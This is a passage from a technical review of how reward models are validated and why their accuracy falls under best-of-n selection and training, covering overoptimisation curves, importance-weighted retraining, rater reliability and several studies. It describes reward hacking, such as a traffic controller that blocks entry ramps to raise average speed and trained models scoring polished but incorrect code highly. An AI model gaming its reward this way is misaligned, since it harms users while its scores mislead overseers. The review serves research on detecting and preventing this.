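Yano and colleagues also tested a way to stop drawing answers early without knowing which are correct. The method fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stops when n passes the estimated turnover point. At n = 8,192 this saved 21 to 32 per cent of the draws for the four reward models and left overall accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

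### An audit of the top scores

Gui and colleagues propose a more direct test, which needs answers already marked as correct or incorrect. For each question, the 32 answers are ranked by score, and the share of correct answers among all 32 is subtracted from the share among the top four. The differences are then averaged over the questions. If the average is negative, the top-scoring eighth of answers is correct less often than a random draw would be.

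They use the result to set a limit on n. They split the questions in half, and if the statistic is negative on one half, they try eight values of n from 1 to 32 and choose the one that gives the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise, they keep n at 32. They then measure whether the limit improved accuracy on the other half, and repeat the procedure with the halves swapped.

The main test used the PPE data, whose 32 answers per question come from four language models. The questions cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on each of these five subjects, for a total of 65 combinations.

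The statistic was negative in six of the 65 cases, all on MBPP+, the set of Python programming problems. So nearly half of the 13 reward models failed on code.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Pairs ordered correctly | Top four minus average | Best n | Accuracy lost between the best n and n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
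| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Four of these reward models order fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so they do badly on typical programs as well as on the highest-scoring ones. A developer who checked their ordinary accuracy on code would have rejected them. But a developer who relies on ordinary accuracy can miss a reward model that helps at small n and harms at larger n. Only Eurus-7B met the researchers' strict definition of that pattern, and its ordinary accuracy was poor too.

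This explains why the new statistic predicted where a limit would help only about as well as ordinary accuracy did. Each of the 65 combinations gives two tests, and in nine of the 130 tests the limit chosen on one half clearly improved accuracy on the other. Eight of the nine were in programming and one was in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The statistic ranked a test with a useful limit above one without it 98.3 per cent of the time, against 97.2 per cent for ordinary accuracy, a difference well within sampling error. The spread of the highest scores, which can be calculated without marked answers, ranked them correctly only 35.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

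Setting a limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average in the six bad combinations, and by 0.85 points across all 65. A softer rule, which picks at random among the 32 answers but favours those ranked higher, did almost as well.

The results also depended on which language model wrote the answers. Eurus's top four programs were 13.0 points better than average when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the programs, but 12.7 points worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five bad combinations also changed sign when a different language model wrote the answers. An audit of a reward model on one language model's outputs may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another's, even for the same task.

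Gui and colleagues found that the incorrect programs with top scores looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13 per cent longer and more likely to run without a syntax error, define the requested function and include documentation. This fits the idea that the reward model is worse among its highest scores because some bad outputs look professional, but the researchers didn't change these features to see whether the scores would change.

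A second experiment used four reward models to score 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of model and dataset had a statistically supported downturn. When Tulu-3 8B received only the answers to the MATH problems, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then dropped by 6.0 points by n = 256. But replacing each question with a placeholder, while keeping the usual conversation layout, didn't produce a clear downturn. The unfamiliar layout of the answer-only input may therefore have mattered as much as the missing question.

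The audit detects only severe faults. In the running example, the top eighth of answers should have ratings about 1 standard deviation above average. If the line flattened enough to shrink this lead to 0.1, the statistic would still be positive. The audit also can't isolate a fault in the top 1 per cent, because the top four of 32 answers cover the top 12.5 per cent. And because it uses correctness, it doesn't test whether a reward model can tell a very good answer from a good one, the distinction that worried Bai and colleagues.

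### When training puts more weight on the top

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses that distinction and extends the argument from best-of-n to training against a score. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises the language model for moving away from its original outputs. Its exact solution multiplies the probability of each original output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows more change.

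Suppose that both quality and score are evenly spread from 0 to 1 among the original outputs, and that each level of quality always gets the same score. The reward model's only faults are then errors of ranking. The expected quality after training is

∫₀¹ Q(q) e^(q/β) dq / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

This is V(n) with different weights, which also grow steeply towards the highest scores. The distance the outputs move from the original ones depends on β, and ranking errors don't affect it.

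With β at 0.1, selection is about as strong as best-of-9, and a perfect reward model gives an average quality of 0.90. If the reward model reverses the order of the worse half of outputs, the average is still 0.90. If it reverses the order of the better half instead, the average falls to 0.60. Accuracy measured on random pairs would be the same in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward model that ranks only the top 10 per cent of outputs correctly approaches the best possible result once training has moved the outputs a moderate distance. But real reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and those errors can lift bad answers into the top group.

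Their experiments used rubrics in place of a trained reward model. For each prompt, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a smaller model checked which ones an answer met. An answer's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. The researchers then improved the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 two answers and asking for criteria that would separate them. The answers came either from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or from a better one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the last version, they came from a varied set of strong models.

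To test accuracy, they compared each rubric's preferences with GPT-4.1's on 1,000 prompts. The high-quality pairs of answers came from Qwen3-8B and the low-quality pairs from its less-trained base version. They also trained the base version with each rubric as the reward and counted how often GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting model's medical answers to Qwen3-8B's.

| How the rubric was improved | Accuracy, high-quality pairs | Accuracy, low-quality pairs | Wins after training, medical prompts |
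|---|---|---|---|
| Not improved | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One pair of better answers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs of better answers | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four pairs of better, varied answers | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The 26-point gap between 66.2 and 40.3 per cent isn't a measure of real decline, because the two sets of pairs come from different models and may differ in how similar the answers are. Range restriction could therefore account for part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also counted ties as errors, so accuracy can fall below 50 per cent even when the rubric is no worse than chance. Two very good answers may tie more often because they meet all the same criteria.

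Comparisons within a column are more informative because every rubric was tested on the same pairs. Using one pair of better answers raised accuracy by 5.5 points on high-quality pairs but only 0.5 on low-quality ones, and raised the share of wins by nearly 5 points. Using one pair of good answers had the opposite pattern. It improved accuracy on low-quality pairs more than one pair of better answers did, but hardly raised the share of wins. This supports the claim that accuracy on the best answers matters most for training.

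The last two rows support it less well. Adding variety slightly lowered accuracy on high-quality pairs but raised the win rate by 3 points, so something else must also have helped. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers chose this to avoid a mismatch between training and evaluation, but it leaves open whether people would have agreed with its judgments.

### How common real decline is

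Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found clear downturns on maths and reasoning tasks, although the PPE results could suggest that developers need to worry only about code. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them mainly with an open reward model called OASST. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers. It fell from 11.5 to 8.5 per cent on a set of 500 MATH problems, and from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two small Skywork reward models.

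For a GSM8K problem about how much more laundry one person does than another, the OASST reward model scored one long, step-by-step answer above 99.8 per cent of all answers. That answer contained a mistake halfway through and arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100. Its final number was also not in the required format, so some of the measured decline may come from wrong formatting rather than bad reasoning.

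Yu and colleagues removed most of the decline on GSM8K by penalising unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and subtracted the network's prediction error from the score. With this penalty, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1 per cent. This suggests that the answers the reward model scored too highly were unlike most of the language model's answers, and is consistent with Bai and colleagues' point that reward models have few high-scoring examples to learn from.

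Several differences could explain why Gui and colleagues found no clear downturn on the same two sets of maths problems. They used a different language model and mostly newer or larger reward models, and they stopped at 256 answers. OASST dates from 2023, and Yu and colleagues wanted a setting in which to test a remedy, so their results are better evidence that severe downturns happen outside code than of how common they are.

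Outright downturns in the average therefore appear uncommon at the values of n developers usually choose, at least for checkable tasks and reward models that do reasonably well on typical outputs. They are more likely when the reward model is weak, the task is unlike its training data, or n is in the hundreds. An average over many prompts can also hide a downturn on some of them, as it does in Yano and colleagues' data.

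Much less is known about flattening, which may well be more common. Laplace errors alone would produce it, as would a reward model that scores competent answers above poor ones but doesn't score excellent answers above competent ones. Checking only whether the top answers are better than average will miss it. A rising best-of-n curve doesn't rule it out either, because the gains shrink as n grows even when the line is perfectly straight. To detect flattening, a developer has to compare the top outputs' ratings with the ratings the straight line predicts, and none of these studies did this with human ratings.

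## Training against the reward model

Best-of-n can only return answers that the original language model wrote. Training changes the language model, so a developer who validated the reward model on the original answers needs to know whether the validation result still holds for the trained model's answers. In the simplest, ideal case, training only makes some of the original answers more likely and others less likely.

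### Reweighting the original answers

The exact solution to the usual training objective multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by e^(s/β), where s is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this penalty as a constant, here β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is measured in nats and is 0 if the model hasn't changed.

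To see why this solution is exact, let Z be the average of e^(s/β) over the original answers. Dividing the reweighted probabilities by Z makes them add up to 1. Call the result the target. The objective, which is the average score minus the penalty, then becomes

average score − β × KL(trained, original) = β ln Z − β × KL(trained, target).

Training can't change β ln Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the trained model equals the target.

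Suppose the original scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the normal curve e^(−x²/2) by e^(x/β) gives, apart from a constant factor, e^(−(x − 1/β)²/2). This is the same curve with its mean raised to 1/β and its standard deviation unchanged.

As with best-of-n, the reweighting depends only on the score, so the line and the scatter around it don't change. But here the spread ratio u is 1, so the restriction formula predicts no fall in the correlation. In the running example, the correlation would stay at 0.60 and pairwise accuracy at 70 per cent, however far training went.

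Best-of-n behaves very differently from training against the reward model, even at the same KL divergence from the original model. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Under exponential reweighting, the mean score rises by the square root of twice the KL divergence.

| Best-of-n with | KL divergence | Mean score, best-of-n | Mean score, reweighting | Correlation, best-of-n | Correlation, reweighting |
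|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| n = 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| n = 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The difference arises because best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely. At the same distance as best-of-16, exponential reweighting makes an answer that scores four standard deviations above average about 340 times as likely, so probability shifts from lower scores to the highest ones.

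The constant spread depends on scores being normally distributed. If scores have an upper limit, they bunch beneath it and the spread narrows. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β at 0.1, u would be 0.35, and a correlation of 0.6 would fall to 0.25. A long upper tail can widen the spread instead. A developer should therefore measure u from the trained model's answers to each prompt. If the correlation has dropped but the spread hasn't narrowed, range restriction can't be the reason.

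### Answers outside the validated range

Even in the ideal case, training soon relies on scores that are rare in the validation data. If training raises the mean score by three standard deviations, half of the trained model's answers score higher than all but one in 740 of the original model's answers. At a distance of 20 nats from the original model, the average answer would have a score that the original model reaches about once in eight billion attempts. Bai and colleagues report distances typically below 100 nats, and they set the penalty so low that it probably had little effect.

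Real training also produces new answers rather than just reweighting a fixed set. It adjusts parameters that the language model uses for every prompt, so its answers change across prompts, for example by getting longer. An answer from the trained model may then have the same score as an original answer but a different mix of strengths and faults. The Thorndike corrections relate a group to a selection from it, so they don't apply to answers that weren't in the original group.

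Bai and colleagues trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Many of their early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising people to seek professional help whenever they expressed displeasure. In a later run, the trained model's harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside the range. The same reward model was therefore closer to the edge of its data on harmlessness prompts than on helpfulness prompts.

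The repeated reply also shows a loss of variety. A language model has finitely many possible answers of limited length, so one of them has the highest score. With a weak enough penalty, training would eventually put nearly all the probability on that answer. The restriction formula can account for the narrower spread, but not for a change in what a given score means.

### Overoptimisation curves

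Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurements of what happens as training continues. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

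Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The average gold score, measured from the original model's average, followed

d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and

d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. If scores were normally distributed and ratings rose linearly with them, the average rating would rise in proportion to d under exponential reweighting, and very nearly so under best-of-n. The term with b therefore measures a departure from this ideal case. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, so it declines more gradually.

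Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences instead of the gold score.

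Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Only part of the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score is evidence of a worse reward model. Independent normal errors make quality rise more slowly than the reward model's score, but they never make it fall. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or the relationship between score and quality had changed. They thought the main cause was that the reward model was scoring answers unlike those in its training data.

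Those answers didn't have to be new, since the gold score also fell with best-of-n, which uses only the original model's answers. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead of the KL divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score, but at a far larger KL divergence, because a model can change in many ways that don't affect its score.

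A KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance but not the gold score. It had an effect similar to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also calculated that if a developer retrains the reward model on fresh labels k times at equal distances, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. Retraining reduces the loss from the b term but leaves the slower rise caused by ordinary errors.

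In one example from the study, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold reward model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold reward model has faults too, and it may share some of them with the models trained on its labels. The curves can't show a decline in quality that both the gold model and those models miss.

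### Two reward models from the same data

Bai and colleagues split a set of real human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and scored its answers with both. The two average scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust to this training than smaller ones.

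Some gap between the two scores would appear even if both reward models were as accurate at high scores as at other scores. If their scores correlate at 0.8, ideal reweighting raises the second score only 0.8 times as fast as the first, because it also favours outputs that the first model overrates. But that gap would grow from the start of training, in proportion to the first score. A long period of agreement followed by divergence suggests that the relationship between the two scores changed during training.

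Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, ran the same test with best-of-n. They trained two reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used one to choose answers. The gap between the two models' scores widened as n rose to 256. The straight-line model also predicts this widening. With a correlation of 0.8 between the scores, the gap would grow from 0.21 standard deviations at n = 4 to 0.57 at n = 256. Finding a real decline therefore requires comparing the gap with the rise in the selecting model's score, not just checking that the gap grows.

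The gap was smaller for a second kind of reward model, in which a language model scores each answer on 13 features, such as relevance and readability, and a simple formula combines the scores. These models may be more robust, but both copies use the same feature scores, so errors in those scores can't produce a gap. Bai and colleagues similarly warn that the two reward models in their own test may fail in the same way because they were trained on the same kind of data.

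### Accuracy loss as covariate shift

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats the problem as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. The language model starts to write different answers during training, but people's opinion of any given answer doesn't change.

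Collecting more comparisons of the original answers won't necessarily help. A reward model is rarely flexible enough to match human preferences everywhere, so fitting it favours accuracy on the answers that are common in its training data. Even with unlimited comparisons, the best fit for the original answers usually isn't the best fit for the trained model's answers.

The researchers' remedy is importance weighting. Partway through training, they retrain the reward model on the same human comparisons, but weight each pair according to how likely the current language model is to write it. If one answer has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the pair counts six times as much. This requires no new answers or labels.

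They first tried the method on a toy problem in which each output is a point on a plane and the reward model is a very small network. They measured pairwise accuracy on points drawn from the current policy, which is the measurement developers would most want for a language model. Accuracy began high and fell quickly as training moved the points elsewhere, while the true reward rose and then fell. Some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred only because points that lie closer together are harder to rank. Retraining the reward model with importance weights restored accuracy near the current points, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible.

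For language models, Ackermann and colleagues measured the quality of the trained models' answers instead of the reward model's accuracy. They used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to compare those answers with reference answers.

| Task and language model | Wins before training | Wins after standard training | Wins after three rounds of their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
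| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Short chats, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chats, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. The improvement is consistent, but importance weighting may not be the main reason for it. Exact weights vary enormously for whole answers, so the researchers flattened them. A pair that had become a million times less likely still counted about 98.6 per cent as much as one whose probability hadn't changed.

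The method also changes the KL penalty, which in each round measures distance from the latest language model instead of the original. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training won 59.6 per cent of the time. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full method raised it to 71.7 per cent. Retraining the reward model therefore accounts for perhaps 4 of the 12 percentage points gained.

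The method may also slightly reduce variety. Among 20 answers to each chat prompt, a classifier found an average of 11.9 distinct meanings after standard training and 11.3 after three rounds of the new method. Ackermann and colleagues don't give the figure before training, so we can't tell how much variety training itself removes.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same explanation, citing Ackermann and colleagues for the claim that the problem worsens as the language model drifts from the reward model's training data. This is plausible, but their language-model experiments show it only indirectly, through win rates. Using GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold reward model gave a similar improvement, from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent, again without human raters. Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous test, in which people compare answers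 from snapshots of the language model saved during training, so the developer can see whether human preference rises along with the reward model's scores.

### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Correlation can fall after training without the answers getting worse. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, separate the two in a formal definition of reward hacking. They call a score a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the original model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that score produces a lower true reward than the original model's.

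One example is a traffic simulation in which a program controls a few cars among many human drivers. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But a program trained to maximise average speed makes its cars block the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the original correlation contains no information about it.

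Laidlaw and colleagues tested five settings, including a language model for which a larger reward model served as the true reward. In all five, the correlation broke down under optimisation and the true reward fell. They use the breakdown to explain hacking, but they count a case as hacking only if the true reward falls below its original level. Best-of-16 in the running example lowers the correlation from 0.60 to 0.38, but it is not hacking because the answers improve. A line that flattens at high scores is not hacking either, if the answers remain better than the original ones.

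They also prove how much a correlation can guarantee. Measure both gains in the original model's standard deviations. Let χ² be the average, over the trained model's answers, of how many times more likely each answer has become, minus 1. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With a correlation of 0.6, the guaranteed gain from best-of-4 is 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 under the straight-line model. The guaranteed gain is positive up to n = 7 and disappears at n = 8. Larger values of n may well be safe, but we can't prove that from the correlation among typical outputs.

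The theorem is a reason to penalise χ² instead of the KL divergence. An answer that has become 400 times as likely counts as 400 in the average that gives χ², but only as about 6, the natural logarithm of 400, in the one that gives the KL divergence. The χ² penalty therefore falls much more heavily on answers that the original model hardly ever wrote.

In the language-model experiment, the original model had a true reward of 16.37. Training lowered it to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. Both penalties clearly prevented hacking, but the difference between them is small compared with the variation between runs. The experiment also doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping, because the run without a penalty wasn't stopped before the true reward collapsed.

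### Why accuracy doesn't settle how well training goes

Even perfect accuracy on the trained model's answers wouldn't ensure good results. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Best-of-n also depends only on their order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Training, however, also depends on the size of the differences between scores. Under exponential reweighting, a small increase in 1/β raises the mean score by that increase times the current variance of the scores. If a language model's likely answers all have nearly the same score, weakening the penalty in this way has little effect.

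*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for the gradual updates used in practice. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. A reward model with perfect accuracy but tiny score differences can therefore train a language model more slowly than an inaccurate one.

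To test this, they used a gold reward model as the true reward and trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs. Some pairs came from the language model they were going to train, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public set of answers by other models. They built a sixth reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order.

| Share of training pairs from the language model itself | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
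|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback answers and the lowest on the language model's own. UltraFeedback answers may be more varied and therefore easier to rank, which would explain part of the difference between the two columns but not why the ranking of the reward models is almost reversed. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback and low accuracy on the language model's own answers gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking.

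After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlation is largely due to one artificial model that was perfectly accurate but designed to make training slow. The figures also cover only the start of training. Over longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models than with the gold scores, and could then fall.

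Razin and colleagues also trained several language models against four public reward models, and no single reward model gave the best results for all of them. The reward model that scored lowest on the first RewardBench gave the most varied scores, and the scores it gave rose the most during training, but its inaccuracy kept the true reward from rising as much.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, compares three public preference datasets using a ready-made reward model. HelpSteer3 had the largest average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, suggesting that the reward model handled it well, but once training began the model had difficulty scoring answers to HelpSteer3 prompts consistently. The developers instead used prompts from Bai and colleagues' dataset, with a penalty on length. The reward model supplied every score during this training and the developers collected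 no new human labels, so they couldn't tell from a rising score whether people still agreed with the reward model.

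## Human raters also agree less on selected outputs

We need new human ratings to check whether people still agree with a reward model after selection or training. But raters also disagree with one another, and they disagree more about outputs that all scored high, because those outputs differ less in quality. An accuracy of 62 per cent among best-of-16 winners is easier to interpret if we also know how often two raters agree on which of two winners is better.

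### How selection lowers reliability

The reliability of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than rating error. If two raters make independent errors of the same size, reliability equals the correlation between their ratings. Reliability averages a little over 0.5 when two supervisors rate the same employees.

Suppose a single rating in the running example has a reliability of 0.60. If the variance of ratings among typical answers is 1, real differences contribute 0.60 and rating error 0.40. Best-of-16 lowers the variance of ratings to about 0.75. The raters are as careful as before, so error still contributes 0.40, which leaves 0.35 for real differences. Reliability among the selected answers is therefore 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.46.

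In general, if R is the reliability among typical outputs and R′ the reliability among selected ones, then

R′ = 1 − (1 − R) / (1 − ρ²(1 − u²)).

The denominator is the variance of the selected outputs' ratings, as a fraction of the variance among typical outputs.

Psychologists use the same equation in reverse, because they usually know how well supervisors agree about employees and want to know how well they would agree about all applicants. Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, give an example where hiring halves the spread of test scores and the test correlates with performance at 0.30 among those hired. A reliability of 0.60 among employees then corresponds to 0.69 among applicants. Psychologists have studied this fall in reliability much less than the fall in validity. Fife, Mendoza and Terry (2012) wrote in *The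 Assessment of Reliability Under Range Restriction* that researchers had largely ignored it.

Selecting by a reward model's score can lower reliability only so far. Even the strictest selection leaves the quality differences that the reward model can't detect, and raters can still agree about those. In the running example, reliability never falls below 0.375.

This limit does not apply when answers are selected on quality itself. If a developer could keep exactly the best fifth of typical answers, reliability would fall from 0.60 to about 0.25. Research on grant applications comes close to this case, because it often covers only proposals that reviewers already consider excellent. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports that seven earlier studies found reliabilities between 0.00 and 0.50 for several reviewers combined, but some of those studies covered only a narrow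 range of applications, such as the top 18 per cent. An analysis of the full range gave about 0.6.

One of the studies of top proposals reported a reliability of exactly zero. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, used the full range of proposals submitted to the US National Institutes of Health and the American Institute of Biological Sciences to show that an estimate of zero is likely in many situations when the sample contains only proposals of similar quality. They advise against estimating reliability from restricted samples in ordinary peer review, partly because each proposal has few reviewers. A developer can collect far more ratings than a funding body, but a small set of selected outputs could still produce an estimate of zero even if the raters agree somewhat.

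### Which reliability to use in a correction

Psychologists estimate how well a test predicts performance, rather than one supervisor's imperfect rating of it, by dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For a reward model, the same calculation estimates the correlation between its scores and the average rating that an unlimited number of raters would give.

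The reliability has to come from the same group as the correlation it corrects. Psychologists need the reliability among employees if they correct for unreliability before range restriction, and the reliability among applicants if they correct for range restriction first. Brown and colleagues prove that the two orders give the same answer. In their example, a correlation of 0.30 among employees becomes 0.64 either way. Using the wrong group's reliability gives 0.69 if the psychologist corrects for range restriction first, and 0.61 if the psychologist corrects for unreliability first.

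A developer working from typical outputs to winners can use the same two methods. The first corrects the correlation among typical answers to 0.60 / √0.60, or 0.77, then applies the restriction formula, which lowers it to 0.55 among the winners. The second divides the winners' uncorrected correlation of 0.38 by √0.46, which also gives 0.55. Dividing 0.38 by the typical answers' √0.60 instead gives 0.49, which understates the correlation among the winners.

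If a different reward model selected the outputs, the Case 3 formula also uses the correlation between that model's scores and the ratings. Brown and colleagues point out that this correlation needs the same correction for rating error, or the final estimate will be too low.

The restriction formula's predicted accuracy of 62 per cent already allows for the lower reliability of ratings among winners, because the scatter around the line includes rating error. Lowering the prediction again for this reason would count the same error twice.

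### The rater ceiling

Even a perfect reward model would sometimes disagree with a rater, because raters make mistakes. Its correlation with the ratings can be no higher than the square root of their reliability, a limit often called the noise ceiling. The next table adds the raters to the running example. In each row, the perfect reward model scores the same winners, which the ordinary model selected.

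| Draws per winner (n) | Reliability of one rating | Two raters agree on a pair | Reward model agrees with a rater | Perfect reward model would agree with a rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 67% | 65% | 75% |
| 16 | 0.46 | 65% | 62% | 74% |
| 64 | 0.44 | 64% | 60% | 73% |

The reward model's 62 per cent among best-of-16 winners is eight points below the raters' 70 per cent on typical answers, but only three points below the raters' figure on the same winners. Some gap remains because selection uses the reward model's own score, which reduces the differences the reward model can detect more than those raters can detect. Falling slightly behind the raters on selected answers is therefore not evidence of a real decline either.

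Measuring rater agreement on the winners is most useful when rating error has grown. Suppose raters find excellent answers hard to compare, and the variance of their errors doubles. The reward model's accuracy among best-of-16 winners then falls to 60 per cent, two points below the prediction, although its scores are as good as before. Agreement between two raters also falls, from 65 to 60 per cent, and the corrected correlation is still 0.55. With only one set of ratings, the developer would wrongly attribute the two-point shortfall to the reward model.

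The ceiling also depends on how many ratings each output has, because averaging cancels out independent errors. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tests a model that predicts how safe people find the places shown in images. The model's predictions correlate at 0.125 with single ratings and at 0.262 with each image's average rating, and even the higher figure is only about 35 per cent of the ceiling. A perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.87 with twenty. A developer who collects one rating for each typical output and five for each selected output could therefore find higher agreement on the selected outputs just because they have more ratings.

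*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) computes two reference points: the average correlation between each rater and the mean of the others, and the square root of the reliability of the averaged ratings. A reward model can exceed the first by being more consistent than a single person, but if the raters' errors are independent, it can exceed the second only by chance.

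Some outputs are also harder to rate than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling on a model's correlation with human ratings when rating error varies between items. The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two rounds of ratings of the same items, so the estimate can be checked directly by collecting a second round.

### Errors that raters share

A rating reflects the output's quality, a bias that raters share, and the rater's own error. If two raters are both impressed by a confident tone, they will agree, and a reliability estimate will count that agreement as quality. Averaging more ratings reduces only the raters' individual errors.

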